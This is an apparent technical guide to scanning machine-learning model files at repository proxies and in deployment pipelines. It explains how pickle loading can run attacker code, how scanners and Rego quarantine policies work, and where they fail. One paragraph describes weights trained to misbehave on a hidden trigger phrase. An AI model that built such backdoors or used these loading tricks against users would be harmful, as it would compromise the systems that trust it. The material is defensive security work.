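# Scanning machine-learning models at a repository proxy and in deployment pipelines

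## How a model file reaches an organisation, and how it can do harm

A trained machine-learning model is a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced, often billions of them. Few organisations train their own large models, and most download pretrained ones from a model hub, a public site where anyone with an account can publish a model. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, 2026).

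Model scanning means checking such files for signs of harm before anyone uses them. It resembles the virus scanning of email attachments and exists for much the same reason: some model formats can contain instructions that a computer runs as soon as somebody opens the file. An organisation can scan at the internal server its downloads pass through, or during the automated steps that build its software. A scan at either point could find different things depending on the files that arrive and what the receiving software does with them.

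### From the hub to a running service

A model file usually reaches an organisation when a developer runs one line of Python. With Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, that line might be `AutoModel.from_pretrained("org/model-name")`, which downloads the model and loads it into memory.

A model arrives as a folder of files. A configuration file gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts. The library uses these to build an empty model, then loads the weights into it. The weights of a large model are split across several files, with an index that shows which file holds each block of numbers. Tokenizer files define how to cut text into the units that the model reads. Some repositories also contain Python source code. A developer can use a model for months without opening any of these files.

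The one-line download doesn't specify which version of the model to fetch. Each model on Hugging Face has a repository with a history of changes, and a branch name such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0` is only a label within that history. The publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can later move the label to different files. A commit hash, a 40-character string, always identifies the same exact revision. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a program that looks for security problems in Python code, flags any Hugging Face download that gives no revision, or gives a branch or tag instead of a commit hash.

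Many companies route model downloads through a proxy repository, an internal server that fetches the files the first time someone requests them, keeps a copy and serves that copy from then on. The copy remains available if the publisher deletes the original, and the company can block models in one place. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a vendor's guide, gives a rule for such a server that blocks every model Hugging Face's own scan has not marked safe. However, a harmful file that reaches the server also stays there until somebody removes it.

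The developer then writes a program around the model and submits it to the company's code store. That starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps that runs whenever something changes. A build server fetches the code, installs the packages it needs and runs the tests. It then packs the result into an image, sometimes with the model inside, and the last step puts that image on the machines that serve customers. The model may load on the developer's laptop, on the build server during a test, and in the running service. Code hidden in the model would run each time with whatever access that machine has, and build servers often hold the credentials for deploying to production.

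### What happens when a pickle file loads

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main framework for building models, traditionally used it to save model weights. Python's manual warns that a pickle can execute arbitrary code while it loads. No patch can remove this risk because it comes from how the format works.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter, the pickle virtual machine. The machine keeps a stack, a pile of items that the instructions add to or take from. When the instructions end, the item on top is the loaded object. The manual page for *pickletools*, a Python tool that prints these instructions without running them, shows the pair (1, 2) in pickled form. Using only what is in the file, the machine puts 1 and then 2 on the stack, joins them into a pair and stops.

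An object of a programmer's own making takes more. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* saves an object of a class called `Data`, which has a single field, `important_stuff`, containing the text "42". The file is 62 bytes long. After a few bytes that give the format version and the length, the instructions run as follows. (The table leaves out byte `94`, which recurs throughout and only stores an item for reuse.)

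| Bytes | What the virtual machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `8c 08`, then text | Adds the text "__main__", a module name | "__main__" |
| `8c 04`, then text | Adds the text "Data" | "__main__", "Data" |
| `93` | Takes both names and imports that class from that module | the class `Data` |
| `29` | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class, no arguments |
| `81` | Takes both and creates a new object | an empty `Data` object |
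| `7d` | Adds an empty dictionary | the object, { } |
| `8c 0f` and `8c 02`, each with text | Adds "important_stuff" and "42" | the object, { }, "important_stuff", "42" |
| `73` | Puts the pair into the dictionary | the object, {important_stuff: 42} |
| `62` | Fills in the object from the dictionary | the finished object |
| `2e` | Stops and returns the top item | |

The important step is `93`, where Python looks up a class by name and imports it. The file holds only the name, so the code behind it must already exist on the machine that loads the file. The format doesn't limit these names to code related to models.

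Another instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result on the stack. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a legitimate use, in which a library saves a block of weights as a call to `read_weights_to_tensor` with a file name. When the model is loaded, that function runs and reads the weights. If an attacker substitutes the name of a function that runs operating-system commands, loading the model runs those commands with all the permissions of the person or service that loaded it. The rest of the file can still load normally, so the user gets a working model and sees nothing unusual.

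*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions by whether they import something, invoke it, or alter an existing object. Altering is usually harmless, since a loader has to fill lists and dictionaries, but a pickle can also import an object that belongs to the running Python program and change it. The harmless `Data` file contains all three kinds of instruction, so a scanner has to check what a file imports or calls rather than flag every file that does either.

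A scanner also has to find the instructions in the file. A PyTorch model file is typically an archive, such as a ZIP file, containing one or more pickles. The framework's loader locates the pickles, the pickle virtual machine runs their instructions, and the resulting objects make up the model. A scanner that unpacks the archive differently from the loader may examine the wrong part, or nothing at all.

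Estimates of how common pickle files still are vary with the repositories surveyed. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier survey included old models that people still download, and it identified pickle files by extension alone, so the difference does not show that pickle use collapsed in a single year. New publishers probably do use pickle less, but the old files stay in circulation and some of the new ones are very popular. The most downloaded pickle model in the later survey, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

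### Safetensors and GGUF

The obvious remedy is a file format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022, and its specification describes the full layout in a few lines. The first eight bytes give the length of a header written in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The header lists each block of numbers with its type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is numbers. For instance, a two-by-two block of 16-bit values takes up eight bytes, so its entry would give the positions 0 and 8. The header can also hold free-form text notes, but it has no way to name or call a function.

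According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100 MB limit on the safetensors header keeps a malformed file from exhausting a machine's memory. The software that reads the format could still have bugs, but an outside audit, summarised in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, found no critical flaw that led to code execution. Hugging Face gave the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. Transformers now loads the safetensors version of the weights wherever one exists, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. However, publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, and other software may still load it.

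GGUF is a file format for programs that run language models locally, such as llama.cpp. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines a single file that contains a short header, a list of named values, a description of each block of weights, and the weights. The named values can be numbers, true-or-false values, text, or lists of these. As with safetensors, loading the file means reading data into memory.

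One of those pieces of text, the chat template, is itself a program, however. A chat model needs a conversation in a particular layout, and the template produces it using Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and variables. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, written in May 2026 by a developer of software that runs such models, puts the template for Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines and notes that the software must run it every time someone adds a message. A GGUF file has no code of the kind that makes pickle dangerous, since nothing in it can import a Python function, but what its template can do depends on the restrictions set by the program that runs it.

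Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that model files for the Keras framework, like pickle files, can include arbitrary code, in this case through Lambda layers. It adds that code inside a weights file is not always malicious.

### Code that arrives beside the weights

Converting every weights file to safetensors would still leave Python source code in the repository. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer have to publish the code that computes it, because the Transformers library doesn't include it yet. The library will run that code if the user adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the download line. Python files with certain names, such as those that begin with `modeling_`, then run during loading, with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, came with a Python configuration file that runs this way.

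Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of those repositories hold text-generation models, which many companies now want. The study also ran four common scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, over the custom code, and none reported anything in the parts that run on loading. This result doesn't show that the code was clean, because the scanners look for harmful content inside model files and were not built to judge source code. An organisation that lets people set `trust_remote_code` can therefore run unexamined code even when a model scan is clean.

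Bandit, which does read source code, found 3,803 places in the same Hugging Face repositories where the code downloads something else without pinning a revision. A company that pins the model to a commit hash also pins the Python files, but not what those files download.

The main protection for most users is that the setting is off by default, but this has not always worked. In July 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported that the security firm Zafran had found several ways for a repository to run its code in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, without the user's consent. The library made its check and loaded the code in separate steps. One flaw relied on somebody changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests. Pinning a commit hash prevents this attack. Another flaw made the library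 skip the check when it loaded a model from a local folder, as companies that store their own copies may well do. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the point where the code loads.

Transformers had a milder fault. In September 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, reported that versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 could save a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for consent. The file did not run unless the user agreed, and Hugging Face rated the fault low in severity when it released a fix in 5.17.0. Still, on a machine with an affected version, a Python file in the library's cache is not evidence that anyone approved it.

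Code can also come from packages that the publisher tells users to install, in a requirements file or on the model's page. These packages come from an index such as PyPI, the public collection of Python software. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) points out that such community-run indexes lack automated security vetting. Installing a package can run code and importing it always does, so a package can do harm even if the model file is clean. Each new package also gives a pickle file more functions to call, because pickle can call only what is already on the machine. A scan of the model's own files does not cover these packages.

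### Harmful code, altered files and trained misbehaviour

The threats described so far involve code that runs when someone loads a model or prepares to load it. Most scanners look for this kind of threat, which is also the easiest to define because a file either contains a function call or does not.

An organisation may also receive files that differ from the ones the publisher released. Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An attacker can copy a good model, change it and publish the result under a similar name as an improved version. An attacker who takes over a trusted account can replace the files in the original repository. Files can also be changed on a mirror, in a proxy or in a local cache while the hub's copy stays clean. The study focuses on Python code, but weights and configuration can be changed in the same ways.

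Pinning a model to a commit hash protects against only some of these attacks. It protects a company that pinned a good revision before an attacker took over the account, but not someone who chose an impostor's repository, which has valid hashes of its own. A tampered mirror or cache can return files that differ from the requested revision, so the hash helps there only if a program checks the received files against what the hub published.

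A model's weights can also be trained to produce harmful behaviour. For example, someone could train a spam filter to let through any message that contains a certain phrase. The file can be valid safetensors with no accompanying code, and the publisher may have released it in exactly this form. In that case, listing imports and checking for alterations would both find nothing, because the fault is in the weights themselves. Kellas and colleagues count such manipulation of models and data among the risks of reusing other people's models, separately from injected code. Finding it requires testing how the model behaves, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never try it.

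The threats can also combine. Code in a pickle can replace the model's weights while the file loads, causing the model to misbehave.

### Reading a file and running it

Vendors advertise "offline" scanning, but the word has two largely unrelated meanings. As used here, an offline scan examines a stored file without loading the model, though the scanner may have an internet connection or even be a third party's cloud service. "Offline" can also describe a machine that has no network or doesn't use it. Hugging Face recommends the Transformers setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` for machines that work from weights downloaded beforehand. This setting stops the library from contacting the hub, but it doesn't affect what a pickle does when it loads. A malicious file on a disconnected network may be unable to send anything out, but it can still delete or change anything it can reach.

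Static scanning is offline, meaning that it doesn't load the file. For a pickle, the scanner reads the instructions, collects the name of everything they import and compares the names with a list. It finds no names for the pair (1, 2) and one for the `Data` file.

A scanner can use a list of forbidden imports and pass anything not on it. This causes few false alarms, but the list can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that it would have to include every dangerous function in practically every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the firm uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that fetched a different model from the internet when loaded, and the scanners there did not flag it.

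Trail of Bits took the opposite approach with its own tool, Fickling, which has a list of permitted imports and treats all others as unsafe. The list includes only imports that cannot run code, read or set the attributes of objects, reach other Python objects or start a second round of unpickling. Popular models use the same few imports, so a short list drawn from 3,000 files seemed to be enough. In the firm's own test, Fickling stopped every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, but Qin and colleagues later found that it flagged nearly every harmless file in a newer sample.

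PyTorch applies a permitted list later, when the model is loaded. Its restricted loader, the default from version 2.6 according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, refuses any function outside a small approved set. This is a strong defence where people leave it on. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries switch off the restriction in their own code so that their models keep working, which leaves users relying on scanners again.

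Both kinds of list judge an import by its name and ignore how it is used, a weakness that better upkeep won't fix. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name, helps an attacker reach functions that a list would otherwise block. Some harmless image-recognition models also need `getattr` to rebuild themselves, so a list that blocks it to stop attackers will break those models too.

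Dynamic scanning loads the model in an isolated environment and records what it does, rather than relying on names. The scanner logs the process's requests to the operating system and looks for those a model has no reason to make, such as starting another program. Pradhan and colleagues note that this takes more computing power than reading the file and can miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. It also means running code that may be malicious, so the isolation has to hold. Qin and colleagues left one such tool out of their comparison for that reason. Isolation can also hide harmful behaviour. If a payload starts by downloading its second half, the download will fail on a machine with no network, and the scanner will have only the failed attempt to go by.

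## Hugging Face's own scanners and the proxies that act on their verdicts

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, so several scanners have checked most models before a company downloads them. A proxy repository can block models based on the results, so the company does not need to run its own scanner. However, the proxy then repeats any mistakes that Hugging Face's scanners make.

### What the hub runs on each upload

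According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit to a repository triggers a scan, and results can take a few minutes. As of 2026, the hub uses both free and commercial tools.

Hugging Face scans pickle files with picklescan, an open-source scanner that it built with Microsoft. Next to each file, the hub lists the imports that picklescan found and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face maintains the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and tells users that the final check is their responsibility.

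ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, scans all files. For years it detected only ordinary malware, but Cisco has since added detection of dangerous code in common model formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. Cisco also runs a separate system, Cerberus, which scans new files when the hub notifies it that a repository has changed. According to Cisco, Cerberus sends its findings directly to Cisco's own security products. A third free check mainly protects publishers by searching for passwords and keys they have uploaded by accident.

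The two commercial scanners are Guardian, from the security firm Protect AI, and one from JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking packages. Hugging Face added Guardian in October 2024 and JFrog's scanner in March 2025, and its documentation still listed both in July 2026. Guardian scans the files in public repositories. JFrog's scanner extracts any code it finds in a model and analyzes what the code does, which Hugging Face says is meant to reduce false alarms.

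Hugging Face added VirusTotal, a large database of malware reports, to its scanners in October 2025. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) promised continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public repositories, but it describes a lookup. When someone opens a repository's page, the hub checks whether VirusTotal has analysed a file with the same hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, as each file in the repository. The hub does not send the files themselves. This works well for known malware that somebody has uploaded again, but a newly built malicious model has a new hash, so VirusTotal will probably have no record of it.

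### What the user sees

The hub's website shows a badge with each file's scan result. VirusTotal (2025) added a link from its own result to the full public report. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting, is running or has failed. If any file in a repository is unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

The warning does not stop anyone from downloading the model. Cloudsmith's guide uses a demonstration model that calls Python's `eval` function when loaded, and its author downloaded the model from the hub as usual. Protect AI offers automatic blocking only to Guardian's paying customers. Hugging Face sometimes takes repositories down. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), it disabled 13 in November 2026 on the day their owner published them, including one malicious model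 that had drawn no warning.

Someone who downloads models with Python may never see the warning on the web page. A command-line user raised this problem on Hugging Face's forum, in *Is there any way to get model scan results*. The reply pointed to the `expand` option, which makes the hub return the scan results along with the list of files. A program can therefore check the verdict before it downloads anything, but a developer has to add that check.

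The hub combines the scanners' results into a single label by taking the most severe one. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested how this works by uploading 11 files with Hugging Face's permission. Six were exploits for flaws that they had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for saving models from the scikit-learn library. The flaws had been public for several weeks. The other five were Keras files for comparison, some with Lambda layers, which can hold Python code. Picklescan and ClamAV raised no alarm on any of the 11, so the labels depended on the commercial scanners. These were some of the results:

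| Uploaded file | Guardian | JFrog | Hub's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for one Keras flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Exploit for another Keras flaw | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| `.keras` file, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
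| Two Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

Taking the most severe result caught two malicious files that one of the scanners had missed, but it also flagged a harmless one. The Skops result is the most worrying, because neither commercial scanner supported the format and the hub still labelled both exploits "Safe". Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models. A user cannot tell from the label alone whether a scanner checked the file and found nothing or did not support its format.

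Scanning seems to reassure people. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models whether a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model, and 39 said yes. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and their own contacts.

### How many models are unsafe?

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is nearly seven issues per affected model. If each affected model was in a separate repository, about 3.7% of the repositories had issues.

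Protect AI counts any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. A Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer therefore counts, so the 51,700 are not all attacks. The policy is defensible for a company that wants no code in its models, but the total is a poor measure of how many publishers mean harm.

JFrog argued in March 2025 that most such warnings were wrong. It examined all the models on the hub that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. Scanning had flagged many of them for using Python's `getattr`. One image-recognition model, for example, used it to find its own `forward` function, which is the normal way to run a neural network. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", one of which had 3 million downloads a month, and argued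 that users were learning to ignore the label.

JFrog also claimed in its announcement that its scanner "eliminates 96%" of the hub's false alarms. The count doesn't support this different claim, because if 96 out of 100 alarms are false, a second scanner might avoid all 96 or only half. The figure also isn't a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models that a scanner flags. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 harmless models and 40 malicious ones, and a scanner flags all 40 along with 960 of the harmless ones. Then 96% of its alarms are false, but its false alarm rate is just under 1%.

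Both companies were assessing their own products. Protect AI sells Guardian, and a high count of unsafe models makes a scanner look necessary. JFrog judged which of the older scanners' alarms were false using the method it was launching as a replacement. I would take the 96% figure as little more than a sign that the pickle warnings were very noisy. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their two files with harmless Lambda layers, JFrog's scanner labeled both "Unsafe" and reported malicious code that wasn't there.

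A more recent count suggests that deliberate attacks may be rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them, from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. The article concentrates on malware hidden in GGUF files, so the scan may have missed other kinds of attack. Still, the gap between five and 51,700 is far too wide for growth of the hub or differences in coverage to explain, and most of it probably comes from what each party chose to count.

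### Two Cloudsmith policies

Cloudsmith's proxy can use the hub's label to decide whether to allow a download. Developers set `HF_ENDPOINT`, which tells Hugging Face's software which server to contact, to the proxy's address and otherwise work as before. According to Cloudsmith's *Hugging Face Repository*, each hub repository becomes a package with the same full name, such as `microsoft/kosmos-2.5`, and each commit becomes a separate version. If a developer requests `main`, the proxy resolves it to the current commit.

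The proxy also collects the hub's scan results. A company can then write policies in Rego, a language for stating rules about structured data. Each policy reads a record about the package and sets a value called `match` to true or false. The company separately chooses what happens on a match, such as having the proxy quarantine the package.

Here is a shortened record for an invented model that the hub has flagged:

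```json
{
  "v0": {
    "package": {
      "format": "huggingface",
      "name": "example-org/summariser"
    },
    "model_security": {
      "availability": "COMPLETE",
      "scan_summary": "UNSAFE"
    }
  }
}
```

The `availability` field shows whether the hub has finished scanning, and `scan_summary` holds the combined label. The following policy, adapted from one that Cloudsmith published, admits a model only if the scan is complete and the label is "SAFE":

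```rego
package cloudsmith
import rego.v1

default match := false

scan_ok if {
    input.v0.model_security.availability == "COMPLETE"
    input.v0.model_security.scan_summary == "SAFE"
}

match if {
    input.v0.package.format == "huggingface"
    not scan_ok
}
```

All the conditions inside a pair of braces must hold. For the invented model, the scan is complete but the summary isn't "SAFE", so `scan_ok` fails, `match` becomes true and the proxy quarantines the package. Cloudsmith's log of the decision includes the full output from each of the hub's scanners, so a reviewer can see which one flagged the model.

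Cloudsmith's original is written the other way round. It matches if `availability` is anything other than "COMPLETE" or `scan_summary` is anything other than "SAFE". The two versions agree as long as both fields exist. They part ways when the record has no scan data at all, because in Rego a comparison with a missing field simply fails:

| Scan data in the record | Adapted policy | Cloudsmith's original |
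|---|---|---|
| Complete, "SAFE" | Admits | Admits |
| Complete, any other label | Quarantines | Quarantines |
| Not complete | Quarantines | Quarantines |
| Missing | Quarantines | Admits |

The last row could matter for models that employees upload to the proxy, since these never passed through the hub's scanners. A company that trains its own models might therefore prefer the original, but it should make that choice deliberately.

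The second policy admits only publishers on a list. Because the package name begins with the publisher's name, the rule can take everything before the slash and look it up:

```rego
package cloudsmith
import rego.v1

default match := false

approved := {"microsoft", "nvidia"}

publisher := split(input.v0.package.name, "/")[0]

match if {
    input.v0.package.format == "huggingface"
    not publisher in approved
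}
```

In the record above, `publisher` is `example-org`, which isn't on the list, so `match` is true and the proxy quarantines the model, whatever the hub's scanners concluded. The policy does not match `microsoft/kosmos-2.5`, so that model goes on to the scan-result policy. The proxy would quarantine a model from an impostor called `micros0ft`, because the publisher's name must be identical to one on the list.

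A model's name is weaker evidence of its origin when somebody uploads the model directly. Cloudsmith's upload instructions use `microsoft/kosmos-2.5` as the example name, and the rule would not distinguish that upload from a copy fetched from the hub. The company would have to restrict who can upload, or check where the package came from.

Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* recommends a different publisher policy, in which a match with an approved publisher makes the model available immediately and skips every later policy. This is meant to save time on publishers such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. The policy applies mainly to models that the proxy fetched from the hub, which avoids the problem with uploads. But if someone stole an approved publisher's password and uploaded a malicious pickle, the proxy would serve it even if every scanner on the hub had flagged it. Using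 the list of approved publishers as an extra condition, as in the rule above, avoids this and takes little extra work.

Cloudsmith also offers a policy that blocks 16 file extensions, including `.pkl`, `.bin`, `.keras` and `.gguf`, regardless of scan results. It suits a company that has settled on safetensors. The policy matches if even one file in the repository has a listed extension, so it also blocks the many safetensors models whose repositories still contain an old pickle file. The list omits `.skops`, the extension of the exploits that the hub labelled "Safe". A list of permitted extensions would be safer, as with imports, because it would block anything not listed.

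### Sonatype's separate verdict

Sonatype, another supplier of package-management software, divides the work between two products. Sonatype's *Securely Manage Hugging Face AI Models* presents Nexus Repository as the proxy, which gives a company one place to fetch and store models. Repository Firewall identifies and blocks malicious models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sonatype launched Hugging Face support in both areas in March 2025.

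On this description, Nexus Repository alone gives a company a cache and a central point of control, but it does not stop downloads of models that the hub has flagged. Repository Firewall adds verdicts from Sonatype's own analysis. Sonatype says it can also block models that break company rules, such as those on licences.

The Cloudsmith policy repeats the hub's mistakes, whereas a company using Sonatype depends on Sonatype's verdicts. If the hub labels a malicious file "Safe" because no scanner there supports the format, the Cloudsmith policy admits it. Sonatype might catch it if its own tools support the format. This independence from the hub is useful, but its value is hard to estimate because the company is relying on a single vendor whose product page gives no error rates. JFrog sells proxy products that work similarly, using JFrog's verdicts.

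Sonatype may also judge parts of a repository separately. Sonatype Nexus Community's *Details for Hugging Face support*, which covers a browser extension, tells users to expect several components from one hub repository because publishers often supply the same model in several formats. If the firewall also treats these formats as separate components, it could block an old pickle file without blocking the safetensors copy in the same repository.

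### When the hub's verdict is late, disputed or out of date

A company that downloads a model within minutes of its release may do so before the scanners finish. The scan-result policy then quarantines the model, normally for a short time. But some scans never finish. One of the Keras exploits that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded stayed in JFrog's queue even after they uploaded it again. The policy would have correctly quarantined that file, but a harmless file with the same problem would also stay in quarantine until somebody intervened. Admitting models with unfinished scans would avoid the delay, but it would have let the exploit through.

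Scanners often disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that the hub may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, and vice versa. A policy that uses only the combined label follows the most severe verdict. When that verdict is a false alarm, someone has to read the log and decide whether to release the model.

Requiring two scanners to agree before the proxy blocks anything would reduce this work, but the uploads by Digregorio and colleagues suggest that it would be a mistake. Only Guardian flagged one of the Keras exploits, and only JFrog flagged the `.keras` file with the malicious Lambda layer. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) provides similar evidence from a neighbouring field. It compared three scanners on 67,453 add-ons for AI agents and found that 81.9% of the add-ons that drew any alarm drew it from only one scanner. Koc did not try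 to establish how many of the alarms were correct, so the study shows that the scanners detect different things but not which of them are right.

Verdicts can also change after a model has reached the cache, because scanner makers update their products to detect new kinds of attack. Protect AI had used more than 200 reports from outside researchers to update Guardian by April 2025, so a file that passed one month could fail the next, but only if it was scanned again. Hugging Face used to rescan a repository whenever a visitor opened its page, but its current documentation mentions only scans of new commits. JFrog rescans every few hours.

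A new verdict on the hub protects the company only if the proxy retrieves it. Cloudsmith's guide to these policies explains that the proxy captures the hub's scan data but gives no schedule for refreshing it. If the proxy records "SAFE" when it first fetches a model and never checks again, it will keep serving that copy after the hub changes the label. A company can ask the vendor how its proxy behaves, and it can schedule a job that requests the hub's current results for every cached revision.

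Publishers can also change the model itself. In the main campaign that Düzgün found, the attacker first uploaded GGUF files with hidden malware, then released an update that added the part that put it to use. Cloudsmith would treat such an update as a new version, with its own record for policies to check. Developers who had pinned the earlier commit would not receive the update but would still have the hidden malware on their disks. Those who requested `main` would get the new version if the hub's scanners passed it.

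Quarantining a cached model stops further downloads but does not affect copies already on laptops, build servers and production machines. To find those, the company needs the proxy's record of who downloaded which revision.

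## JFrog Artifactory as a checked proxy for Hugging Face

JFrog's repository server, Artifactory, can act as a proxy for Hugging Face that relies on JFrog's verdicts rather than the hub's. According to JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*, a remote repository serves as the proxy, fetching models from the hub and caching them, while a local repository holds models that employees upload, and a virtual repository puts several of these behind one address. The remote repository accepts only `https://huggingface.co` as its source, so a company can't use it for a mirror or another hub.

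### One request from start to finish

A developer first points Hugging Face's software at the proxy with a few environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start:

```bash
export HF_ENDPOINT=https://company.jfrog.io/artifactory/api/huggingfaceml/hf-remote
export HF_TOKEN=<Artifactory identity token>
export HF_HUB_ETAG_TIMEOUT=86400
export HF_HUB_DOWNLOAD_TIMEOUT=86400
```

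As with Cloudsmith's proxy, `HF_ENDPOINT` replaces the hub's address. The token identifies the developer to Artifactory, not to Hugging Face. For private models, an administrator stores a separate Hugging Face token in the proxy's settings. The two timeouts let the client wait up to a day because a large model can take a long time to download.

The developer then asks for a model at an exact revision. This call requests the model that JFrog uses as its example:

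```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

commit = "54ef2872d33bbff28eb09544bdecbf6699f5b0b8"
snapshot_download("nsi319/legal-pegasus", revision=commit)
```

The client sends this request to Artifactory, which looks in its cache for that revision and, the first time, finds nothing. If the company uses Curation, JFrog's product for blocking unwanted components, Artifactory checks the model against the company's policies and returns an error if they block it. Otherwise it fetches the files from the hub, stores them under the commit hash and sends them to the developer. The next person who requests that hash gets the stored copy. Libraries such as Transformers request only the files they need, so the cache sometimes holds only part of a revision, and Artifactory then has to fetch the rest.

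In JFrog's older storage layout, the cached model looks like this:

```
hf-remote/models/nsi319/legal-pegasus/
    54ef2872d33b.../
        <time of download>/
    main/
        <time of first download>/
        <time of second download>/
```

If the request names `main`, or gives no revision, Artifactory saves whatever the branch points to in a new dated folder under `main`. Suppose one developer downloads the model on Monday, the publisher changes it on Wednesday, and a colleague runs the same line of code on Thursday. The proxy now holds two versions under `main`, and the two developers have different files without knowing it. Artifactory records an identifier with each version, so an administrator can still retrieve Monday's copy. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the client on each developer's machine also keeps a small text file for each branch with the commit hash the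 branch last pointed to, but the next download overwrites the file.

Artifactory's record of which commit `main` points to can also be slightly out of date, because Artifactory caches information from a public source for a period that the administrator sets. JFrog's *Artifactory Release Notes* give 30 seconds as the upcoming minimum for remote repositories on the cloud version. If this setting governs branch names on Hugging Face, a longer period would delay malicious updates and the publisher's fixes equally. A request for a specific commit hash doesn't depend on where `main` points.

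A hash is weaker evidence in a local repository, because the person who uploads a model also types in its revision. JFrog's example upload uses a string that looks like a commit hash, but nothing in JFrog's description suggests that Artifactory compares it with the hub. A second upload under the same revision replaces the first, and the earlier files are lost. Artifactory refuses the second upload if the user lacks the "Delete/Overwrite" permission, so a company that wants revisions to stay fixed can withhold that permission from most people.

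### The new storage layout of 2026

JFrog has been retiring the folder layout shown above. Since Artifactory 7.111, new Hugging Face repositories have used the Machine Learning layout instead. JFrog's *Machine Learning Repositories* describes it as a common structure for several kinds of model package, including Hugging Face and PyTorch. Virtual repositories for Hugging Face, which JFrog added in September 2025, work only with the new layout. Xet, the hub's newer way of transferring files, also requires it.

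JFrog has given customers conflicting instructions about migrating older repositories. *Hugging Face Repositories* tells administrators to migrate them before June 2026 "to preserve complete functionality". *Deprecations in Process* says the migration is automatic and users don't need to do anything. Administrators would do better to check each old repository than to rely on either statement.

The migration takes one menu command, but it is harder for a company whose sites copy repositories from one another, because the two layouts are incompatible. The company has to pause the copying and convert every site before resuming. An administrator can undo a failed migration, but this restores a snapshot taken at the time of the migration and deletes any model added since. In-house scripts that find models by folder path may also need changes.

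### Curation checks a catalogue entry

JFrog offers three checks for models. They run at different times and do not examine the same thing:

| | Curation | Xray | `jf malicious-scan` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The model's entry in JFrog's catalogue | Models stored in Artifactory | Files on a local disk |
| When it runs | When somebody requests a model | After Artifactory has stored the model | When somebody types the command |
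| Can it block a download? | Yes | In local repositories | No |

Curation checks a model's existing catalogue record "instead of downloading and scanning the file", according to JFrog's *Stop Risky Components Entering Your Software Supply Chain*. The check is quick whatever the model's size, and a harmful file never has to enter the company's cache. But Curation relies entirely on what JFrog already knows about the model.

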